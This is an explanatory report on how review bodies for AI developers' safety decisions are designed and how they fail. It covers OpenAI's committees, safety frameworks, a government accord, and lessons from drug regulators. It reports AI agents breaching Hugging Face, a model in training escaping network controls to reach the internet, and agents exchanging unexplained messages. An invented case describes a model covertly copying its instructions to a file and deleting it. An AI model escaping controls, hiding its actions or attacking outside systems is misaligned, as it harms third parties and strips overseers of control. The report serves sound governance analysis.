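# How to design bodies that review AI developers' safety decisions, and what to do when they deadlock

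## What is a safety decision, and what does it mean to review one?

A safety decision is a company's judgement about whether an artificial intelligence model is safe enough for the next step, such as further training, use by the company's own staff, or release to the public. Companies still make these decisions themselves, many times in the life of a single model, but a growing number of committees, trusts, auditors and regulators now examine them, and some can overrule them. Legislatures, drug regulators and arms inspectors faced the same design questions long before AI companies did: who should sit on such a body, what it may see, what it may forbid, and what happens if its members cannot agree.

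A developer first pretrains a model on an enormous body of text and other data, from which the model learns patterns. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The most capable models, called frontier models, now also work as agents, writing and running code, using tools and working for long stretches without a person directing each step. Such a model can do damage before its developer releases it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, 2026).

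### From training to withdrawal

The earliest safety decision is whether to begin training. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to guard the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, or how closely its behavior matches what its makers intend. If the improvements fall short in January, Anthropic will wait longer, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

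Once training is under way, the developer has to decide whether to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Senior management normally makes these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, the chief executive or someone they designate makes every final decision.

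The next safety decision is whether to use a model inside the company. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and it may then reach code, messages and infrastructure that it could not touch in a sealed test environment. It may also help to build its successor. Anthropic is trying out a rule for that case. For 14 days after a leading model finishes training, the company will not use it in research meant to make the next generation more capable, though safety and security teams may use it if Anthropic has found it safe for internal work. Here too, the developer's own management decides. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons Business,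 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, counts controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in current regulation.

Release is the safety decision that outsiders notice. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) calls it "a decisive moment", because it is the developer's chance to find faults before others do. A company can limit a release by putting out a smaller model first, or by letting customers use the model only through its own servers, where it can check who they are and cut them off. It can also hold the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

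A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own machines by switching it off, but it can't withdraw published weights, because copies are already on other people's computers. Developers' policies cover withdrawal in less detail than release. If there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing, OpenAI's framework commits the company only to checking that evidence and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient.

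The last decision is whether to restart after a pause. Stopping can be fast and can fall to whoever is on duty. When OpenAI's monitoring raises a highest-priority alarm, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they must pause the activity. Restarting is slower. After the July incident, OpenAI went through its suspended research workloads one at a time. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that in September a model in training got past network controls and reached the internet, and that the company stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days. A committee could convene within 11 days but not within 30 minutes, so the restart is a more natural place for review than the stop.

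### Thresholds and safety cases

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. In 2025 OpenAI undertook to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI considers test scores when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it makes the decision by what it calls "holistic judgment". On 7 August 2026 it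 concluded that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, while others that met new, stricter security requirements could run. Whether those requirements satisfied the 2025 promise is also a matter of judgement, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given step is acceptably safe. The developer has to show that the step is safe, and cannot go ahead just because no one has shown that it is dangerous. Four claims that the research organisation Apollo Research is to assess inside OpenAI illustrate the form. As thezvi lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that the model has not attempted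 it during internal use, and that monitors could detect it if the model reasoned its way towards subversion. The claims depend on one another. If the last is false, a clean record of internal use proves little, because an undetectable attempt would leave the same record. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

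### What a review body does

A review body is a group, separate from those who made a safety decision, that examines the decision and can advise on it, delay it, block it or approve it. Its work differs from testing, which produces evidence. Testers give a model harmful requests to see whether it refuses, or "red-team" it by deliberately trying to defeat its safeguards. Developers still do much of this in-house, as Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026). Some developers now admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with part of an employee's access. OpenAI signed agreements with four such organisations in November 2026. The evaluators investigate and publish their findings, while OpenAI's leadership still decides what to train and release. Testing and review can overlap, since a published finding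 that a safeguard fails comes close to advice.

Review also differs from management, which makes the first decision. A committee that picks the launch date is doing management's job, so its decision needs a separate reviewer. Reviews can vary in depth. Schuett and colleagues describe a board that could assess a model's risks itself, check whether someone else's assessment is reasonable, or commission an outside assessment.

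Review bodies have one of four strengths of power, or a mixture of them.

| Power | What the body can do | Example | If the body reaches no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Recommend | An internal group at OpenAI recommends safeguards, and the leadership accepts or rejects them. | The step goes ahead |
| Delaying | Postpone | Under a proposal by Amodei that Mynavi News describes, a regulator could extend a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve its successor. | The step goes ahead when the time runs out |
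| Blocking | Forbid | The board of OpenAI may reverse a decision by the company's leadership. | The step goes ahead |
| Approval | Consent, or withhold consent | A medicines regulator has to license a new drug before a company may sell it. | Nothing proceeds |

Blocking power and approval power look the same as long as the reviewers agree. They differ in the default outcome, shown in the right-hand column, which is what happens if the body reaches no decision. OpenAI's policy sets an explicit default. Its leadership can decide without the internal advisory group, so the group cannot delay a launch by failing to report.

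Three more terms describe how a body reaches a decision or fails to. A quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present for the body's decisions to count. If a board of five has a quorum of three and only two turn up, their vote is void. A supermajority is a required share of votes larger than half. Under a two-thirds rule, four of the five members must agree, because three are only 60 per cent. A deadlock occurs when reviewers, or two review bodies, disagree and the rules therefore allow no decision. For instance, a developer may need the consent of two committees when one insists on release with monitoring and the other insists on no release.

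A reviewer can make a false approval, which lets an unsafe step go ahead, or a false block, which stops a safe one. For example, a board might clear a model that later helps someone attack a hospital network, or hold back a harmless model that would have sped up medical research. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, a reminder that delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. False blocks are seldom discovered, because nobody sees what the model would have done, while a false approval may end in a visible incident. Reviewers who learn only from visible mistakes will therefore tend to grow more cautious over time, whether or not the added caution is warranted.

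### Why review, and what it costs

The first reason to review safety decisions is that developers make them under competitive pressure, and one that waits may lose customers to its rivals. Amodei, who runs one of these companies, warns that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". Schuett and colleagues recall that Google announced it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic and OpenAI both held work back in 2026 despite this pressure, but an outsider cannot tell from an announcement whether six weeks was long enough.

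Even a decision-maker under no pressure has blind spots. Schuett and colleagues mention diffuse risks that build up across society, and common biases such as giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and left some runs that used tools, including training runs, unmonitored. It widened the coverage after the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders miss things too. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says assessors need to interview employees, who tell them what they are missing.

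A developer's safety decisions can also harm people outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents. Most of the people a bad release would injure are not customers, shareholders or staff, and a company that weighs only its own losses will take more risk than those people would accept.

The most obvious drawback of review is delay. OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow its releases, and a separate review takes more time. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

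Review also increases the risk of leaks. A reviewer needs to see unreleased models, training data and known weaknesses, and each additional person with access is another way for them to reach a competitor or an attacker. Developers respond by placing restrictions on reviewers. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for the redaction of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Such terms make leaks less likely but also leave the public with less information to judge by.

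The least visible drawback of a review board is that it blurs responsibility. If a company's own teams expect the board to catch their mistakes, they may check less carefully, and two layers of review may then find fewer problems than one would alone. Schuett and colleagues note that this problem is worst when the board can do only a quick plausibility check. Executives can also point to the board's approval after an accident. Amodei's proposals for legislation would partly remedy this. Mynavi News reports that under them, a company that complied with every AI rule would still be liable for harm caused by its own lack of care.

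### An invented case

The following case is invented. A developer's chief executive has decided to release a new model, which has passed every test the developer's policy requires and has a complete safety case. An outside evaluator then reports that, in a small share of long tasks, the model stops, copies part of its instructions into a file nobody asked for, deletes the file and carries on. The behaviour has caused no harm. The developer's researchers can reproduce it but can't explain it, and they don't know how long finding an explanation would take. A rival will release a comparable model within weeks.

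The decision goes to a review body of five. Two members would approve the release because the model passed its tests, the behaviour has hurt no one, and customers will soon have the rival's product anyway. Two would block it because the tests did not predict this behaviour and may have missed others. The fifth wants to postpone the vote until someone can explain the file, so no option has a majority.

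## Who reviews AI developers' safety decisions today?

Suppose OpenAI had built the model in the invented case, the one that copies part of its instructions into a file and then deletes the file. The decision to release the model would pass from the researchers to an internal advisory group, then to the company's leadership, and finally to a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company. Much of this process is public because two state attorneys general wrote parts of it into agreements with OpenAI, and the committee's chair has described the committee's work in court.

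### One decision at OpenAI

The researchers would take their findings to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of safety leaders from across OpenAI. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG considers how a model might cause severe harm, whether it has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are strong enough. It can then recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It would probably ask for more evaluation of a habit that nobody can explain. But the SAG only advises, so leadership could reply that it had no time for more tests and release the model with extra monitoring.

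OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024 to make recommendations, and that September made it an independent oversight committee of the board. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release. The committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns. By the time of that update, the committee had already reviewed the launch criteria and test results for one model, o1.

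Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. The other members in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year. Until then, he had both the final say on releases and a seat on the committee that reviewed them. The full board gets its own briefings and can reverse leadership's decision.

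The review process is less definite when a model moves from research into use by OpenAI's own staff. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under that wording, employees could start using a model that neither group has looked at.

### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and policy advocates who consider it a loss for the public.

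Under these agreements, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety or security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In the invented case, two reviewers favoured release partly because customers would soon have a rival's product. An OpenAI director could not vote for release to protect sales, but could still argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of a less careful rival, which leads to the same launch date.

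The agreements also keep the SSC inside the nonprofit and let it require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a model's release. Kolter can sit only on the nonprofit's board, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and see the information it receives about safety decisions (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most*). The company has to give the nonprofit staff and resources free of charge and publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board.

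Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. But the agreements did make those powers harder to remove, because an attorney general can object if the company goes back on its promises. Without such an agreement, a company can rewrite its own committee's rules whenever it likes.

The strength of the SSC's power is less clear. The agreements provide for a contractual approval right, which suggests that a release needs the committee's consent. Kolter has described a weaker power, the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The difference would determine whether a launch went ahead if the committee reached no decision. The contract would presumably settle the question, but when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026, OpenAI had not published it or the board resolution that defines the committee's authority.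 OpenAI also had not explained which of its actions count as matters of safety and security.

### Two requested delays

In November 2025 Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026 he testified in a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and models had waited while the company supplied it. He reported no pushback.

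The testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings. It also suggests that a reviewer can slow a launch without a vote, by asking a question that takes time to answer. However, Kolter is describing his own committee, and he doesn't say which models waited, for how long, what the company changed in the meantime, or how many releases the committee reviewed. Two formal delays would point to a demanding committee if it had reviewed five releases, but not if it had reviewed fifty. The lack of pushback could mean that leadership accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays that leadership could easily tolerate.

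### The Hugging Face incident

Both requests concerned models, and the committee is best known for its power over their release. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested a different part of the system, because it resulted from decisions about internal tests.

Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff looking into suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face came the following weekend. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, and did so only after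 Hugging Face had announced the breach.

The model that escaped was unmonitored because of an earlier decision. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

All of these were safety decisions, and as far as the public record shows, employees made them. The duty to consider only the mission binds directors, so it has little effect on decisions that never reach them. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures, or whether the committee had any part in what followed. Three days passed between the crash and the restart, which was enough time to contact the committee's chair. If nobody told the committee, a stronger power to halt releases would have made no difference, and OpenAI needs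 a rule requiring employees to report warning signs to the committee. If the committee knew and let the evaluations resume, the reporting worked and the committee's judgement was at fault.

Slightly more is public about what happened afterwards. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. On 18 August OpenAI announced its pauses in training without mentioning the committee, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. In September Not For Private Gain was still asking what action, if any, the committee had taken.

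OpenAI's published response to the incident consists largely of technical controls. OpenAI estimates that its wider monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activities it covers. IT之家 reports that the company has also built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. With these controls, staff would have had a much better chance of noticing the July attack and ending it early. The controls do not settle who decides whether a test may resume, or whether anyone outside management hears about it beforehand.

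### The framework and its replacement

The SAG and the leadership work from a Preparedness Framework that OpenAI last revised in April 2025, although the company had committed to reviewing it at least once a year. That version predates the restructuring, so it does not cover the SSC's power under the agreements to require mitigations or stop a release. It also omits the safeguards for a Critical model, a gap OpenAI justified by promising to update the framework before any model reached that level.

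On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI used the old framework to designate Astra its first Critical model. It does not seem to have published a revised framework by December. OpenAI's November account of its practices includes safety cases and a review at each stage, but a description of current practice is easier to abandon than a framework that assigns duties to named groups.

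In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a California law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking it. Not For Private Gain compared the two frameworks and found that the newer one lacks several of the older one's commitments. It does not include a promise to stop developing a model that reaches Critical, and it does not make the SAG responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, and it says the company "may" seek outside input, whereas the older framework provides for outside testing.

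Not For Private Gain infers that OpenAI is less committed to whatever it left out. That may be true, but the omissions are weak evidence of what OpenAI intends, because lawyers generally advise companies to promise as little as they can in a document that exposes them to fines. The omissions do mean that OpenAI risks the least in fines by breaking the parts of its policy that matter most for review.

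### Part-time members and overlapping boards

All SSC members are part-time directors. The nonprofit has hired people to run its grants, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it employs anyone to help the directors oversee the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later Calvin signed Not For Private Gain's report.

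Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said at the same trial where Kolter testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety. This makes some sense, because the people who understand the models work at the company, and a second team at the nonprofit would struggle to keep up with them. But it means the committee depends on the people whose decisions it reviews to have the time and confidence to report bad news.

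The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the SSC, the SAG and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council, they say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny leaking to the press or working with outsiders beyond their mandates, and they ask OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The letter gives only their side, but if they are right about the fear, the SSC will hear about fewer problems, whatever its formal powers.

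Critics also object that the reviewers and the reviewed are largely the same people. In late 2025 Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's, so the other three members of the SSC sat on both. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and Not For Private Gain points out that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. A director on both boards hears about plans early and can raise concerns where the company makes its decisions, but may also have to review a launch that he or she has already supported.

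In September Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer at the company, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He therefore appears to be the second nonprofit-only director that the agreements required by late October. If all four earlier members stayed on, three of the committee's five members still sit on both boards.

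In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and described the figures as rough statements of belief. He also said he was encouraged by how seriously the rest of the committee and the leadership took the issue, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

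OpenAI's annual report on its mission could give outsiders some of the information they need for that. The company had not published its first report by early September 2026; it was due around the end of October. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in the report when and how the SSC had used its authority, what staff and money the committee had, and how it had learned of the incidents that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

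### Other developers

The agreements with the attorneys general bind only OpenAI. For most other developers, the main public evidence about internal review is their published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving a firm commitment more than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher first assessed the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

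The governance criteria cover who makes decisions and who advises on and challenges them, as well as audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median governance score was 20 per cent, but a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each point would have scored 75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues found the largest gaps in independent checks. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. No developer promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

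The table shows how Stelling and colleagues scored five of the companies, and what each framework said about halting work if safeguards proved inadequate.

| Developer | Governance score | Overall score | Commitment to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% | Would pause training of more capable models; weaker wording on deployment |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% | Would halt development of a Critical model; no commitment to withdraw one already in use |
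| xAI | 16% | 16% | "May" shut a system down temporarily if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" |
| Meta | 15% | 21% | Would stop development if safeguards failed, but only for a model that "uniquely" enabled a threat |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% | No clear, binding commitment |

These scores measure what companies had put in writing, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. Google DeepMind is probably the clearest example. It scores just below Meta overall because its framework relies on discretionary wording, but other assessments, which also count safety research and published test results, rank it well ahead of Meta. The authors work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came second on governance with 38 per cent.

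The scores are also starting to go out of date. Anthropic, where a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, replaced its policy in February 2026, so its scores describe the old version. OpenAI's scores don't reflect its agreements with the attorneys general, because Stelling and colleagues considered only the frameworks.

### The White House Accord

Safety review may become more uniform across companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an accord with the Trump administration. It provides for four checks at each company: internal controls on its models, an internal team that monitors their safety, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews whether the company is complying.

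On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates for these measures, the broadcaster CNA reported. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. The controls should monitor the alignment of models and keep the models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, which is roughly what went wrong in July. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have held the first meeting of the board committee.

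The auditor is due up to a month before the standards, and until then it has little to audit against except the company's own description of its controls. The standards are also internal, so a company could set weak standards and meet them. The board committee reviews compliance with the accord, which is a narrower question than whether a particular model is safe to release. The December milestones don't give the auditor or the committee the power to stop a launch. In the invented case, they could establish that the company had run its monitoring as promised and still have no say over the model with the unexplained file.

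The accord is voluntary, and a company that misses a date faces no legal penalty. Most of the other arrangements are also voluntary. OpenAI chose to set up the SAG and could abolish it, and developers that admit embedded evaluators do so by agreement. The main exceptions are OpenAI's commitments to the two attorneys general and the legal duties that California and the European Union attach to safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that even in California, it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

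Companies have kept some earlier voluntary promises and broken others. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve had published one and six had not, including the French developer Mistral. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the document that would normally contain them.

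## What powers and what independence does a reviewer need?

A company can ignore a review body that can only advise, however independent its members are. It can also control a powerful one by choosing and dismissing its members. Review bodies in medicine and social media have had the power to advise on, delay, block or approve decisions for long enough that each power has a track record.

### Advice in clinical trials and drug approval

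In most large drug trials, patients and their doctors do not know who is getting the new drug and who is getting the comparison treatment. The company that runs the trial, its sponsor, normally does not know either. A data monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians sees the results for each group while the trial is still going on, usually in figures prepared by a statistician from outside the sponsor's trial team. If patients on the drug are dying faster, or are doing so well that it would be wrong to withhold it from the others, the board recommends stopping the trial, but the sponsor decides whether to stop.

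Drug trial sponsors seldom refuse their monitoring board's recommendations. In December 2006 the board monitoring a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug Pfizer had high hopes for, reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial at once and abandoned the drug. It could formally have continued, but it would have had to justify every later death to regulators, ethics committees and courts. Its trial team also had no figures of its own with which to dispute the board's. An AI developer's advisers lack that advantage, because the developer's staff run most of the tests and see the results first.

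Monitoring boards can also report concerns to someone other than the sponsor. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its covid vaccine was 79 per cent effective in an American trial. The monitoring board wrote to the company and to the government institute supporting the trial, saying that the announcement might rest on outdated figures. The institute made the concern public within about a day, and AstraZeneca soon revised the figure to 76 per cent. The board had no power to correct the announcement, but because it had also written to the institute, AstraZeneca could not keep the criticism private.

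The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, convenes outside experts to advise on particular drugs, and they vote in public on questions such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. Daval, Teng and colleagues reviewed 409 committee meetings held between 2010 and 2021 and compared the votes with the agency's later decisions (*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, 2023). The FDA acted in line with 88 per cent of the votes. It approved 97 per cent of the new drugs that a committee supported, but turned down only 67 per cent of those a committee opposed.

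Those figures make the committees look more cautious than the agency. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found the reverse in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*. The FDA departed from 22 per cent of the recommendations in their 2008 to 2015 sample, and was usually stricter when it did. The findings may differ partly because a drug that the FDA first refuses and later approves can count either way. Neither study can show how much the committees influenced the FDA, because the advisers and the agency read much the same evidence and would often have agreed anyway. The FDA also chooses which drugs to send to a committee, and it held 50 meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021.

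A public vote at least makes it obvious when an agency overrules its advisers. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether one favourable trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab could serve as the main evidence that it worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug seven months later on other grounds, and three advisers resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, is a co-author of the 2023 study.

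### Delay and approval

Until 1962, an application to sell a new drug in the United States took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence incomplete and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time the company gave up in March 1962, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Later that year Congress changed the default outcome, so that no new drug could go on sale without the FDA's consent.

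Like Kelsey, an AI review body with a fixed deadline could hold a model back only by finding new questions to ask, which is roughly how OpenAI's safety committee has slowed some releases. A body with approval power doesn't have to do this, but it can stop a safe model by doing nothing. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year. Other researchers have attributed part of the drop to other causes, but the drop is large enough that anyone proposing approval power for AI should also say how quickly the reviewers must answer.

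### Binding decisions on small questions

Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to review what its social networks remove or leave up. The board can order Meta to take down or restore a particular post, which is close to blocking power, but it can only recommend changes to Meta's policies. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

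"In part" can cover a lot, and the members are judging their own work. Meta's obedience to the binding decisions is also little evidence that an AI company would obey a similar board when the stakes were high. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas holding back a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars.

### Who can rewrite the standard

Meta also kept the power to write the rules that the board applies. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct without first putting the changes to the board. The board could still rule on individual posts, but Meta had changed what counted as a violation. The board is partly protected because it also judges posts by international human rights law, which Meta can't amend. Yoshino and Lemos recommend that reviewers of AI developers also have a standard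 that the company can't change for its own convenience.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote a more important standard, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models' dangerous capabilities increased. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the original statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' capabilities got ahead of the company's safeguards. One longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the sirens. Under the new version, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

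Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also said that one company could not implement the strongest safeguards without help from governments, which had been slow to act.

A change in a developer's policy can change a reviewer's decision even if the reviewer's powers stay the same. If a reviewer had found in January 2026 that the safeguards for Anthropic's next model were inadequate, the policy then in force would have called for a pause. Under the policy in force in March, the same reviewer with the same evidence would also have had to ask whether Anthropic was far enough ahead of its rivals, and could have concluded that Anthropic should proceed.

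Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a pause does little good if a less careful company takes the lead. But any developer that is level with its rivals or behind them can make the same argument. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November, and when its shares began trading that month its chief executive, Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. But he or a successor can drop that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's listing documents that, apart from letting in embedded evaluators, it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

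A developer could protect reviewers from such changes by requiring their consent before it weakens a standard, or by applying the weaker standard only to models whose review has not yet begun. Anthropic's earlier policy required its board of directors to approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's role was only advisory, so it could not have kept the old commitment in place by objecting.

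### Design choices

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an AI ethics board into five choices: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions are binding, and what resources it has. They list six possible responsibilities, which a board can combine: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing the company's risk management as a whole, interpreting the company's ethical principles, and hearing from whistleblowers.

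The responsibilities suit different kinds of board. Reviewing risk management takes a lot of time and requires expertise that few ethics board members have, so a part-time board is poorly suited to it. A whistleblower needs a contact who is independent of management but can receive confidential information. A board inside the company, or under contract to it, can receive such information more easily than a journalist can.

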